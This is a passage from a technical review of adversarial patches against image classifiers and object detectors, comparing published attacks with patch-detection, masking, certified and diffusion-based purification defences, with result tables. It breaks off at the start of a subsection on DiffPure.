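An object detector finds the objects in a scene and draws a labelled box around each, unlike the detectors in the previous section, which look for perturbations. It is harder to attack than a classifier because it examines many overlapping regions at different scales. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues showed that the stop-sign stickers did not fool the object detectors of the time.

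Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, then built patterns that fooled object detectors. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, took five frames from each video, and used 12 of the videos to compute a single pattern for the sign. The attack mapped the pattern onto the sign in every frame and changed it by one grey level at a time, over hundreds or thousands of steps, to lower the average of the highest "stop sign" scores. They made three patterns this way. They stopped optimising the first two once these fooled the detector on 90% of validation frames. They ran the third much longer, and it became far more extreme.

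They tested two filters that the attack was not designed to counter. One halved the image's resolution and then enlarged it again, and the other applied total variation smoothing. The table gives the number of frames in which the object detector Faster R-CNN still found the stop sign.

| Pattern | Clean sign | Attacked, no filter | Halved and enlarged | Total variation smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
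| Computed for a single image | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Many views, pattern 1 | 110/110 | 1/110 | 8/110 | 8/110 |
| Many views, pattern 2 | 110/110 | 10/110 | 18/110 | 9/110 |
| Many views, pattern 3 | 40/40 | 1/40 | 1/40 | 2/40 |
| Printed, pattern 1 | 109/187 | 121/185 | 118/185 | 116/185 |
| Printed, pattern 2 | 77/159 | 86/201 | 84/201 | 88/201 |
| Printed, pattern 3 | 151/205 | 78/209 | 72/209 | 85/209 |

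Both filters completely undid the perturbations computed for a single image but had little effect on the patterns computed over many views. Printed pattern 3 cut detection from 74% of frames to 37%, and the filters did not restore detection.

Printed patterns 1 and 2 reduced detection in distant frames with trees behind the sign, where a fair comparison with the clean sign is possible. In those frames, the object detector found the clean sign in 47 of 51 and the first two printed patterns in only 13 of 51. Across all frames it found the patterned signs about as often as clean ones, but that comparison is misleading. The clean sign was 20 inches wide and the printed ones 30, and against a bright sky the detector usually missed the smaller sign except at close range. If the filters had repaired the failures in the distant frames, the totals in the table should have risen noticeably, but they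 hardly moved. So these weaker patterns probably also survived filtering in the conditions where they worked.

Lu and colleagues hypothesise that tiny perturbations work by adding up many small numerical effects, which any disturbance can upset. Large patterns, on this hypothesis, work because the network recognises them as features, and recognition is more robust. Their experiment cannot distinguish this from the simpler possibility that the large patterns survived because they were stronger.

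Shrinking an image to half its size and enlarging it again removes about the same share of a pattern whatever its strength, so more of a strong pattern remains. This was probably true of SmoothFool's larger perturbations. Total variation smoothing tends to reduce contrast by a roughly fixed amount, so a strong pattern loses a smaller share of its contrast than a weak one.

The same team's experiments on faces show how much a perturbation's strength can matter. A small perturbation hid the face in all 60 training images, but the object detector still found it in 16 of 20 test images. With a large perturbation, the detector found the face in only 1 of the 20. The experiment tested new views rather than filters, but it used the same method at both strengths.

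The optimisation may also have made the patterns more resistant to the filters. The sign appears at a different size in each training frame, so the attack had to resize the pattern every time. Lu and colleagues note that resizing loses some of the signal and may make the patterns more robust. A pattern optimised under resizing should also withstand a filter that resizes the image. Lu and colleagues did not compare single-image and many-view patterns of equal strength, which would be needed to separate these explanations.

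### Hiding people, and patches made of clusters

Lu and colleagues found that patterns confined to part of an object worked only occasionally on stop signs and never on faces. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys and colleagues designed a patch for a person to carry. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports that the patch, printed on paper, hid people from the object detector YOLO. The attack pastes the patch onto photographs of people with random changes of size, angle, brightness and contrast. It then minimises the highest score that YOLO gives to any object, together with Sharif's smoothness and printability terms.

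Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, tried to make this kind of patch stay effective at different scales. When a camera moves away from a patch, each pixel of the photograph mixes colours from a larger area of it. A fine checkerboard turns grey, while a block of one colour keeps its colour until it shrinks to about the size of a pixel.

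Their attack divides the patch into clusters of nearby pixels with similar colours, and gives every pixel the average colour of its cluster. It repeats this at each step, so the cluster boundaries move as the patch develops. Each pixel's gradient is also replaced by the average over its cluster, so the whole cluster changes together. For example, if a cluster's four pixels have gradients of 3, −1, 2 and 0, each receives 1. The clusters allow sharp edges between flat areas, whereas total variation penalises every sharp edge.

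The table gives average precision, which combines how many people an object detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. Bagley and colleagues take each model's output on clean images as 100, so a lower number means a stronger attack. They computed the patches on YOLOv2 and digitally pasted them into photographs.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv5s | YOLOv5m | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
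| Random noise | 92.2 | 93.8 | 96.7 | 94.5 | 77.7 |
| Thys and colleagues | 25.0 | 33.3 | 74.1 | 72.6 | 51.2 |
| 4,000 clusters | 22.2 | 37.7 | 62.4 | 68.9 | 48.9 |
| 3,600 clusters | 16.3 | 44.2 | 66.5 | 71.1 | 50.6 |

The clustered patches were stronger on YOLOv2, but the margin is hard to trust. When Bagley and colleagues removed the printability term from the Thys patch, as they had for their own, its score rose from 25.0 to 44.6. Removing a constraint should not weaken an attack that much, so results may vary a lot between runs. The two clustered patches also came from a sweep over many settings, which gave them more chances to do well. On the other models the gains were mostly small, and the Thys patch was better on YOLOv5s.

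Clustering did not help when applied to a finished patch, which scored 30.6. Similarly, clipping had ruined finished ℓ1 attacks in Shirian and colleagues' tests.

Bagley and colleagues also compared clustered patches with and without the total variation term, and found a negligible difference in digital tests. This is one of the few direct tests of Sharif's smoothness term, but it is weak evidence about the term's effect on unclustered patches, because clustering had already removed most of the fine detail that the term penalises.

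For physical tests, they showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, at distances of 2 to 9 metres. This kept the pose, position and lighting the same for every patch. The clustered patches lowered the detection score more than the Thys patch did at most distances and angles. However, the results were erratic, and all the patches generally weakened with distance. With real people, both kinds of patch failed in most of the more difficult poses and positions. Physical tests on models other than YOLOv2 went too poorly for the team to report figures.

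### Patches that look natural

A smooth patch can still look odd. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* describes criticism that Sharif's eyeglass frames were conspicuous. Sharif and colleagues had left it to later studies with viewers to test whether people would notice them. "Looks like a normal pair of glasses" is hard to write as a formula. Sharif's group returned to the problem in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018). As *Face De-Identification* (2026) explains, their new method learned from images of real glasses how to generate adversarial ones.

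Hu and colleagues did something similar for patches against object detectors in 2021. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) describes their method as choosing the patch from the images that a generative model can produce. Such a model turns a short list of numbers into a picture, so the attacker can search over those numbers and rely on the model to make the patch look natural. This restriction only removes options, so the best natural-looking patch cannot beat the best unrestricted one at the same task. How much weaker it is depends on the generator and the object detector.

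An attack can look natural and still be effective. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), a face-recognition system with two cameras identified participants in 47.57% of frames without makeup, 33.73% with random natural-looking makeup, and 1.22% with adversarial makeup that looked natural. Most of the drop therefore came from the adversarial design. However, the system was not very reliable even without makeup, and the experiment did not test stronger, unnatural-looking makeup, so it did not measure how much the attack weakens when the makeup has to look natural.

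### Decals in colours that a printer can produce

Shrestha and colleagues measured more directly how much realism reduces an attack's success, using decals for the roofs of vehicles seen from a drone. Their main targets were segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, and an attack succeeded if the network no longer located the vehicle. They ran most of the tests in a simulated city.

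They added constraints in stages. One blurs any detail too fine for the camera to record, since each image pixel spans about seven dots of the decal at their working altitude. Another is a version of total variation guided by a reference design, a plausible-looking decal. It weights the roughness at each point by exp(−‖∇a‖/0.1), where ∇a is the gradient of the design a. The weight is 1 in a flat area and 0.05 at an edge with a gradient of 0.3, so the pattern stays flat inside shapes but can change at their outlines, much as in Zhang and colleagues' image-guided smoothing. The last two constraints limit the decal to a set of inks and keep its colours close to those of the design.

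With a decal 1.2 metres wide, the attack's success rate against one network fell from 4.2% with no constraints to 0.1% with all of them. The number of values the attacker could choose fell from 196,608 to 378. Smoothness was only part of this change, and the team has no equally well-matched results for the stages in between.

Larger decals succeeded more often, but making them realistic still reduced their success. At 2 metres, an unrestricted decal succeeded on 26.5% of vehicles that the network had located, and the realistic decal on 12.7%. A plain grey square of the same size succeeded on 8.2%, so most of the realistic decal's success could have come from covering part of the roof. The paper mainly uses a comparison more favourable to the attack, with the unaltered reference design, which succeeded on only 0.1%.

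Limiting decals to printable colours had a less predictable effect. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were about 46% less vivid than the requested ones. They then compared decals restricted to those measured colours with decals restricted to an evenly spaced set of digital colours, using three runs of each. The measured colours clearly raised attack success on three of six ordinary segmentation networks, in one case from 65.5% to 77.5%, but lowered it on a network that takes text prompts and on two of four object detectors.

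The team tested eleven more palettes and found no support for the idea that printable colours help because they are muted and so produce smoother patterns. With eight inks, making the colours almost twice as vivid changed success only from 15.1% to 14.2%. Success ranged from 3.5% to 13.6% across three palettes that had the same number of inks and similar lightness and vividness, but different hues. Which colours were available mattered more than how muted they were, and the team leaves the reason open.

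The printed decals showed no clear effect. Shrestha and colleagues put them on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed the vehicles at distances equivalent to the simulated altitudes. None of the 21 attacks on an object detector succeeded. They calculate with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or 13.3%, which does not rule out the 12.1% they cite from simulation. But the photographs came from only seven camera positions, and if those from each position count as one trial, the same formula gives a limit of about 35%.

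They tested no defences. They suggest that a decal without fine detail may be harder to detect with defences that look for unusually sharp changes between pixels, but they label this an untested hypothesis.

### Perturbations in a caption band

Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, applied the idea of a plausible location to image files, attacking classifiers that distinguish AI-generated pictures from real ones. They confined the perturbation to a strip at the top or bottom of the picture, where internet memes often have captions. The strip covered 22% of the image's height, and no pixel value could change by more than 16/255. They used PGD with expectation over transformation, averaging over resizing, compression and screenshot distortions.

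Without an attack, one classifier mistook 5.5% of generated images for real ones. A perturbation in the bottom strip, computed separately for each image, raised this to 78%, and a single perturbation shared by all images raised it to 34.5%.

The 78% figure is inconsistent with the 88.5% accuracy in the same row of the paper's table. If half the images were generated, missing 78% of them would limit accuracy to 61%. The paper's second analysis of the bottom strip gives an error rate of 35.6% on generated images and an accuracy of 82%, which are consistent with each other. The lower error rate is therefore safer to rely on, although the paper does not specify whether it refers to separate or shared perturbations.

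Budhkar and colleagues' perturbations are localised, but the attack has no smoothness term to make them spatially coherent, and PGD usually fills the area it can change with fine noise. The perturbations probably survived compression because the attack had included compression from the start. Budhkar and colleagues did not test whether viewers would mistake the strip for an ordinary caption, but faint noise along the edge of a picture does not look much like one.

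## Finding, removing and masking patches, 2018 to 2026

A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so filters that remove faint noise from a whole image often do little against it. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) tested several such filters on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with a patch that covered about 2% of each image. Accuracy under attack was 11.0% with no defence. Rounding pixel values to 3 bits raised it only to 13.4%, total variation minimisation to 14.5% and JPEG at quality 30 to 45.0%. A median filter did better, at 63.9%.

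A patch occupies only one region of a photograph, so a defence can try to find that region and repair or cover it. Most of these defences assume that a patch differs from the rest of the photograph in a particular way, and whether a smoother or more natural patch gets past them depends on that assumption.

### Looking for rough texture

Naseer and colleagues assumed that a patch contains many sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. Their defence has four steps.

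1. Compute the image gradient at every pixel, which is how steeply the pixel values change there. (This is different from the gradient of the loss, which an attacker uses.)
2. Rescale these values so that the smallest in the image is 0 and the largest is 1. Call the result g.
3. Divide the image into overlapping blocks of 15×15 pixels, and set g to zero in every block where its average is not above 0.1.
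4. Multiply each pixel by 1 − λg, with λg capped at 1.

The last step darkens pixels rather than blurring them, even though the method is called smoothing. At the strongest setting, λ = 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its value, and any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black. This setting raised accuracy under the 2% patch from 11.0% to 70.9%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 75.6% to 71.1%.

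A smooth patch could get past the defence at the third step. Suppose a patch 42 pixels wide fades steadily from black to white, and the steepest edge in the picture has a gradient of 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The patch changes by about 0.024 per pixel, so g is about 0.05 inside it, too low for the defence to alter the interior. Blocks on the patch's outline might still exceed the threshold if the background contrasts with it.

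Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, defeated gradient smoothing without requiring the patch to be smooth. They included the multiplication by 1 − λg in the attack's gradient calculation. The block and threshold steps are not differentiable, but the multiplication alone gave the attack enough information. Patches 42 to 60 pixels wide, placed only in the corners of the image, reduced accuracy from 71–78% to 3–14%. With Hayes's digital watermarking defence, which hides regions where the classifier's loss is unusually sensitive to the pixels, accuracy fell from 45–56% to 5–13%.

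In Naseer and colleagues' own earlier adaptive test, the attack succeeded on 18% of images, compared with 88% without a defence. Two differences probably explain why Chiang and colleagues got a different result. Naseer and colleagues' attack used BPDA, which assumes that the filter barely changes the image, whereas gradient smoothing blackens much of a rough patch. Their attack also had to produce a particular wrong answer, while Chiang and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success. Chiang and colleagues measured accuracy but not roughness, so their result does not show whether the successful patches were smoother.

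Ordinary photographs also contain rough texture. *Jujutsu* (2021) points out that thresholds on gradients or sensitivity wrongly flag many clean images. In *Enhanced Local Gradient Smoothing*, Cheng and Wang (2022) report that a small smoothing factor λ leaves the patch working, while a large one destroys detail that the classifier needs. They therefore darken only areas that are both rough and important to the classifier's output.

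*Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing* (Feng, Jha and Prakash, 2022) combines a texture test with two colour tests for images from a driving simulator. The texture test blacks out roughly rectangular areas that contain strong high-frequency cosine waves throughout, unless a depth map shows an object's edge there. One colour test blackens pixels surrounded by many vivid hues, and the other replaces colours that are rare in the training images with the nearest common colour.

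An ordinary patch cut an object detector's mean average precision (average precision averaged over the types of object) from 44.7% to 19.3%. The three tests brought it back to 44.3%. An evaluation team then designed a grey patch, which avoids the colour tests, and divided it with a white cross, presumably so that no textured area was large enough to flag. With the defence in place, this patch lowered the score to 38.0%. It did more damage than the ordinary patch did against the defence, but far less than the ordinary patch did without a defence.

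### Looking for high information content

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, look for regions with unusually high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are. The usual formula for a window of an image is

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of pixels in the window that have value k. A window of one flat grey has an entropy of 0 bits. If half the pixels are black and half are white, the entropy is 1 bit, and if all 256 grey levels are equally common it is 8 bits. Tarchoun and colleagues found that the average entropy of adversarial patches was at least about 30% higher than that of natural images. They also tracked the entropy of a patch while Brown and colleagues' method was computing it. The patch started as a uniform image, and its entropy soon passed the natural average and approached that of random noise.

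Jedi slides a window across the image and keeps the places where entropy exceeds

μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images, w₁ sets how cautious the defender is, and w₂ adjusts the threshold to the current image. If μ is 5 bits, σ is 1 bit and the two weights add up to 0.8, the threshold is 5.8 bits. Jedi discards small, scattered spots because natural high-entropy areas are mostly edges, which produce spots like these. An autoencoder then expands the remaining spots into a complete patch shape, and an inpainting step fills it with colours from its surroundings. *SpaNN* (2025) uses the same steps for detection and flags an image if the filled-in version gets a different answer.

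With this formula, entropy does not depend on how the pixels are arranged. A black and white checkerboard is as rough as a pattern can be, but its entropy is only 1 bit, while a smooth ramp through all 256 grey levels has 8 bits. The ramp could therefore get through gradient smoothing but be caught by Jedi, and the checkerboard could do the opposite. To get past Jedi, a patch needs few distinct pixel values, whether or not it is smooth. A decal made of eight flat inks, like some that Shrestha and colleagues designed, has an entropy of at most 3 bits in the image file, although a camera would add intermediate shades.

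Tarchoun and colleagues tested an attack that limits the patch's entropy. It escaped detection, but they report that the limit considerably reduced the damage the patch did. They also measured how often each defence located a patch. A prediction counted as a success if its intersection over union with the true region (the area the two regions share, divided by the total area they cover) exceeded 0.5. The table gives success rates in per cent.

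| Photographs | Patch | Jedi | Gradient smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Noisy | 87.2 | 44.5 |
| Pascal VOC | Noisy | 90.7 | 34.3 |
| CASIA, indoors | Noisy | 93.5 | 57.3 |
| INRIA, outdoors | Natural-looking | 38.8 | 73.1 |

Jedi did much worse on the natural-looking patch, which came from a generative model. This was also the only patch tested on INRIA, a set of photographs of people in busy outdoor scenes where high entropy is common, so the background may explain part of the drop. Surprisingly, gradient smoothing located this patch more often than it located any of the noisy ones.

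Finding a patch is also different from restoring the right answer. Jedi repaired up to 76% of successful attacks that used natural-looking patches. Tarchoun and colleagues say these patches almost completely bypassed the other defences. Covering part of a patch may often stop it working, even though darkening the whole patch may not.

Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) combine the two assumptions, treating patches as high-entropy regions with many edges. They report an intersection over union of more than 88% on patched images from two datasets.

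### Learning to recognise patches

A defender can also train a network on examples of patches. In Segment and Complete (Liu et al., 2022), the network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. A second step completes the marked shape, and the defence then removes it.

In *DISPATCH*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) compared this defence with Jedi and their own defence, DisPatch, which rebuilds suspicious areas. They tested both noisy and natural-looking patches on INRIA photographs, which avoids the difference in background that complicates Jedi's results. They computed separate patches for each of three object detectors and put one on every person. The table gives average precision in per cent, and higher numbers mean a better defence.

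| Object detector | Patch | No defence | Segment and Complete | Jedi | DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (91.0 on clean images) | Noisy | 49.8 | 57.9 | 75.0 | 90.3 |
| YOLOv3 | Natural | 70.7 | 68.7 | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| Faster R-CNN (96.3 on clean images) | Noisy | 51.0 | 59.7 | 84.2 | 93.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | Natural | 71.3 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 90.6 |
| DETR (94.5 on clean images) | Noisy | 65.6 | 68.3 | 85.7 | 93.2 |
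| DETR | Natural | 87.7 | 86.5 | 90.4 | 92.5 |

Every defence recovered a smaller share of the lost precision when the patch looked natural. On YOLOv3, for example, noisy patches lowered precision by 41.2 points, and Jedi recovered 25.2 of them, or 61%. Natural patches lowered it by 20.3 points, and Jedi recovered 5.3, or 26%. DisPatch recovered 98% of the loss from noisy patches and 66% of the loss from natural ones. Segment and Complete recovered 20% of the loss from noisy patches and slightly increased the loss from natural ones. The pattern held on all three object detectors and for two other defences in the study.

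This is fairly good evidence that a natural appearance helps a patch evade these defences, but natural patches also did less damage before any defence was applied. An attacker would still do better with a noisy patch against Segment and Complete. The natural patch was the stronger choice against DisPatch, though it lowered YOLOv3's precision only to 84.0%. Ma and colleagues did not measure how rough the patches were, so their results apply to natural appearance, not to smoothness itself.

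Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built *NAPGuard* to locate natural-looking patches. It is an object detector trained to find only one kind of object, a patch. Each training image is paired with a sharpened copy, and a loss term penalises differences between the features computed from the two. Sharpening makes the fine detail of the surroundings more like that of the patch, so the detector has to learn subtler differences. At inference, a separate step blurs areas with strong low-frequency content so that fine detail elsewhere stands out.

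Both steps assume that the harmful part of a patch lies mostly in high frequencies. Wu and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work on adversarial examples and say it is reasonable to extend it to patches. The assumption is doubtful as a general rule, since Sharma, Ding and Brubaker's low-frequency perturbations fooled classifiers very well. A smooth, natural-looking patch would be a harder test, because the blurring step might remove some of the evidence.

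The NAPGuard dataset contains 9,266 images with 25 patches, 15 of them natural-looking. On natural patches, NAPGuard's average precision was about 60 points higher than that of earlier methods. Gradient smoothing scored between 3.0% and 13.1% on five kinds of noisy patch, and between 4.1% and 6.4% on three natural kinds. These scores are hard to reconcile with the 73.1% that Tarchoun and colleagues report for it on a natural patch. The different measures may explain part of the gap, since average precision requires boxes ranked by confidence and gradient smoothing produces only a map of suspicious pixels.

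A learned locator may also fail in scenes unlike those it was trained on. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested NAPGuard on patches from a new attack. NAPGuard scored 99.5% on INRIA, whose photographs it had trained on, but only 42.9% to 58.2% on four other datasets. It often drew too small a box or missed the patch, which the paper attributes to the objects being small.

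Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested whether detectors trained on one patch could recognise others. They pasted ten patches onto photographs from ImageNet and COCO, another large photograph collection, and trained simple classifiers on features from existing image networks to separate patched images from clean ones. When training and test images contained the same patch, the best combination of classifier and network was right about 99% of the time. That combination did badly when trained on one patch and tested on the other nine. The best alternative averaged 79.9% accuracy on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet in that test.

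With the best alternative, average accuracy on COCO ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on which single patch was used for training. Kumar and Agarwal warn that results on familiar patches can give a false sense of security. They report only accuracy, so a defender cannot tell how many false alarms to expect, even from the figures for unfamiliar patches.

### Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model

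DisPatch uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The model learned from clean photographs and can fill in a missing part of a picture from what surrounds it. DisPatch is not trained on patches.

1. Resize the image to 512×512 pixels and lay a 32×32 checkerboard over it, so that each square is 16 pixels wide.
2. Hide the white squares and have the model fill them in from the black ones. Then do the reverse, and combine the two sets of new squares into a completely regenerated image.
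3. Measure how much each pixel's colour changed, and smooth the resulting map.
4. Divide the pixels into a group that changed little and a group that changed a lot, using a standard clustering method.
5. Replace the pixels that changed a lot with their regenerated versions, and keep the original pixels everywhere else.

The clustering always produces two groups, so DisPatch replaces some pixels even in a clean image. Ma and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the new content is plausible. Average precision on clean images did not fall for any of the three object detectors. The defence takes 0.32 seconds per image, which Ma and colleagues consider too slow for a self-driving car but acceptable for reviewing recorded video.

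In physical tests, a person wore a printed 12-inch patch indoors and outdoors. The patch hid the wearer from YOLOv3 in 80 to 100% of frames without a defence and in 17 to 26% with DisPatch. The person counted as hidden unless the object detector was at least 90% confident, which is a strict standard for detection. DisPatch also helped against patches designed to make an object detector report something that isn't there. On APRICOT, a collection of photographs of such printed patches, it cut the attack success rate from 42.4% to 24.8%, counting any false object as a success.

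A coherent patch should have an advantage against DisPatch's comparison step. When the model fills in a square in the middle of a patch, the neighbouring squares still show the rest of the patch. The model can use them to reconstruct a smooth pattern closely, so the square's pixels change little, but it cannot reproduce noise, so a noisy patch's pixels change a lot. This may partly explain why DisPatch restored less precision under natural patches.

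Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack aimed at this weakness. It minimised

L_attack + α · (average change in the patch after regeneration)

where L_attack is the original loss for hiding people and α sets how much the attacker cares about evading the defence. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision in per cent.

| Patch | Defence | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | None | 49.8 | 76.1 | 80.2 | 85.7 |
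| Noisy | DisPatch | 90.3 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| Natural | None | 70.7 | 76.5 | 80.8 | 82.6 |
| Natural | DisPatch | 84.0 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

As α rose, DisPatch flagged less of the patch, but the patch also lost most of its effect on the undefended object detector. The two parts of the objective conflicted at almost every step. In this case, predictability did help the patch evade the defence, but the loss of strength outweighed the benefit.

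The test does not rule out a better attack. The first term measures the patch's effect on the original image, but the object detector runs on the repaired one. An attacker could instead optimise the result after repair, averaging over the diffusion model's random choices, and would not need to keep every pixel unchanged. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the detector that uses randomly thinned networks also looked unpromising until they changed the objective.

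### Guarantees that depend only on area

The remaining defences make no assumption about a patch's appearance. After breaking gradient smoothing, Chiang and colleagues proposed the first certified defence against patches. For each possible patch location, it lets every covered pixel take any value from 0 to 1 and calculates the range of values each part of the network could then produce.

Suppose part of a network computes 2a − b, where the patch covers pixel a, which can take any value from 0 to 1, and pixel b is 0.4. The result must lie between −0.4 and 1.6. The defence carries such ranges through all the layers. If they guarantee that the correct class scores highest for every patch location, no patch of that size can change the answer. The ranges tend to grow much wider than necessary, so the network needs special training to keep them narrow. The defence must also check every location,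 and an image m pixels wide has (m − n + 1)² of them for a patch n pixels wide, or 784 for a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image. Later work moved to other methods because this one did not scale well.

PatchCleanser (Xiang and colleagues, 2022) works with an ordinary classifier and covers parts of the image with masks. The defender assumes a maximum patch size and chooses a set of masks so that at least one completely hides a patch of that size, wherever it is. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in two rounds. The first applies each mask separately and looks for predictions that differ from the prediction for the unmasked image. The second takes each mask that gave a different prediction and adds every mask in the set to it in turn. If the prediction stays the same under all of these second masks, the defence returns it. If no mask passes this test, the defence returns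 the prediction for the unmasked image.

A row of eight pixels shows why this works. Suppose the patch is at most two pixels wide, and masks A, B, C and D hide pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 8 respectively. For any two adjacent pixels, at least one mask hides both. Suppose also that the classifier labels the clean row "cat" without a mask, under each of the four masks, and under each of the six pairs of masks. An attacker then changes pixels 4 and 5, and the classifier labels the row "dog".

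- Mask B hides the whole patch, so the visible pixels are the same as in the clean row under B, and the answer is "cat". Adding any second mask also gives "cat", because the clean row passed that check. B therefore passes the second round.
- Mask A leaves the patch visible, so the attacker may be able to force another answer, such as "fox". In the second round the defence adds B, which hides the patch, and the answer becomes "cat". "Fox" fails the test. The same happens to any wrong answer under C or D.

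The defence returns "cat". It also returns "cat" if the attacker leaves the unmasked answer at "cat" and changes only some of the masked answers, because the changed answers fail in the same way.

The proof does not depend on the values of pixels 4 and 5, which could be noise, a smooth ramp or part of a photograph of a cat. Spatial coherence can help a patch pass a texture test, but it does not affect a proof based on the patch's area.

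The proof depends on the assumed area and number of patches. Zhou and colleagues tested square patches 16 or 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, which is 0.5% or 2% of its area. Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames covered about 6.5%. The guarantee also doesn't cover a tint, a warp or a shadow across a whole road sign.

ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for object detectors, can make detection worse when its assumption of one patch per image fails. Most of the images in Ma and colleagues' tests contained several patches, and adding ObjectSeeker to Faster R-CNN lowered average precision against noisy patches from 51.0% to 18.4%.

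### What masking costs, and certificates for patched images

A clean image usually keeps its original answer, since the defence changes it only if the classifier gives the same alternative answer under every second mask. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, classified 81.6% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly when configured for 16-pixel patches. Certified defences that combine answers from small visible pieces of the image reached about 69 to 71%. The greater drawback of masking is that many correct answers come without a guarantee, which requires the classifier to stay right with any two masked areas missing. PatchCURE could certify 63.5% of images against 16-pixel patches and 53.4% against 32-pixel ones.

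The other drawback is the amount of computation. Checking each of k masks alone and in every pair takes k(k + 1)/2 classifications, or 45 for nine masks. PatchCleanser took 38 to 40 hours to certify the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, or almost three seconds per image.

PatchCleanser's certificate guarantees that no single patch could change the answer, but only if the defender computes it for an image known to be clean. A deployed system receives images that may already contain a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a patch has changed the classifier's answer on a certified image, the patched version can never pass the same check, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original answer and the answers then disagree. The defence may still return the right answer for the patched image, but it cannot certify that answer.

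MRCert, Zhou and colleagues' own defence, closes this gap by using more masks. If the answer is the same under every pair of masks, MRCert returns it. Otherwise, it looks for one mask whose answer stays the same when any two more masks are added, which suggests that this mask has hidden a single patch. If it finds none, it looks for a pair of masks whose answer stays the same when any two more are added, in case there are two patches.

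MRCert needs agreement under three masks to return an answer, and under one mask plus any three more to certify it. The certificate means that replacing any one patch-sized region of the received image, with any content, would not change the defence's answer. If the image already contains a patch, one such replacement would restore the clean original. The certified answer must therefore be the one the defence would give for the original, although that answer could still be wrong.

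The table compares MRCert with PatchCURE and VOT, a defence that combines answers from pieces of the image. "Certified" is the share of clean ImageNet images that receive the correct answer and a certificate. The last column is the share for which the certificate would also survive any single patch.

| Patch width | Defence | Correct on clean images (%) | Certified (%) | Certified even when patched (%) |
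|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | VOT | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6 | 63.5 | Impossible |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| 32 pixels | VOT | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 | Impossible |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

MRCert keeps PatchCURE's accuracy on clean images but certifies fewer of them, because it requires agreement under more masks. With 32-pixel patches, it could guarantee a certificate after an attack for fewer than one image in six.

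Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images. With 16-pixel patches, the undefended classifier was right on 14.6% of them, PatchCURE on 67.6% and MRCert on 62.4%. Of the images the patch made the classifier get wrong, MRCert returned a correct, certified answer for 35.1%, and PatchCURE for none. With 32-pixel patches, the undefended classifier got every image wrong. PatchCURE was right on 62.2% and MRCert on 49.0%, but MRCert could certify 24.8%. PatchCURE is therefore the better choice for getting the most correct answers, but MRCert is better when users need to know which answers they can rely on. Certifying the whole validation set took MRCert 34 hours, no longer than PatchCleanser despite the extra masks.

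## Purification with diffusion models, 2022 to 2026

DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) purifies an image by regenerating all of it with a diffusion model, whereas the earlier MagNet used an autoencoder. Many later purifiers are variations on DiffPure. DisPatch also uses a diffusion model, but replaces only suspicious pixels.

Defenders can put DiffPure in front of any existing classifier without training anything on adversarial examples. A diffusion model has also learned what photographs look like at every scale, so in principle it could remove smooth perturbations that a blur would leave.

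### How DiffPure works

DiffPure first adds random noise to the image x that it receives:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

ε is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time t* rises from 0 to 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates how to make the noisy image more like a photograph, and the purifier applies a small part of that change and adds a little fresh noise. This repeats until time 0, when an ordinary classifier labels the result.

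The usual settings are t* = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet, with steps of 0.001, so the network runs 100 or 150 times per image. With the standard noise schedule, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 43 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 66 on ImageNet. Typical attacks change each pixel by at most 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

### Why fine perturbations disappear first

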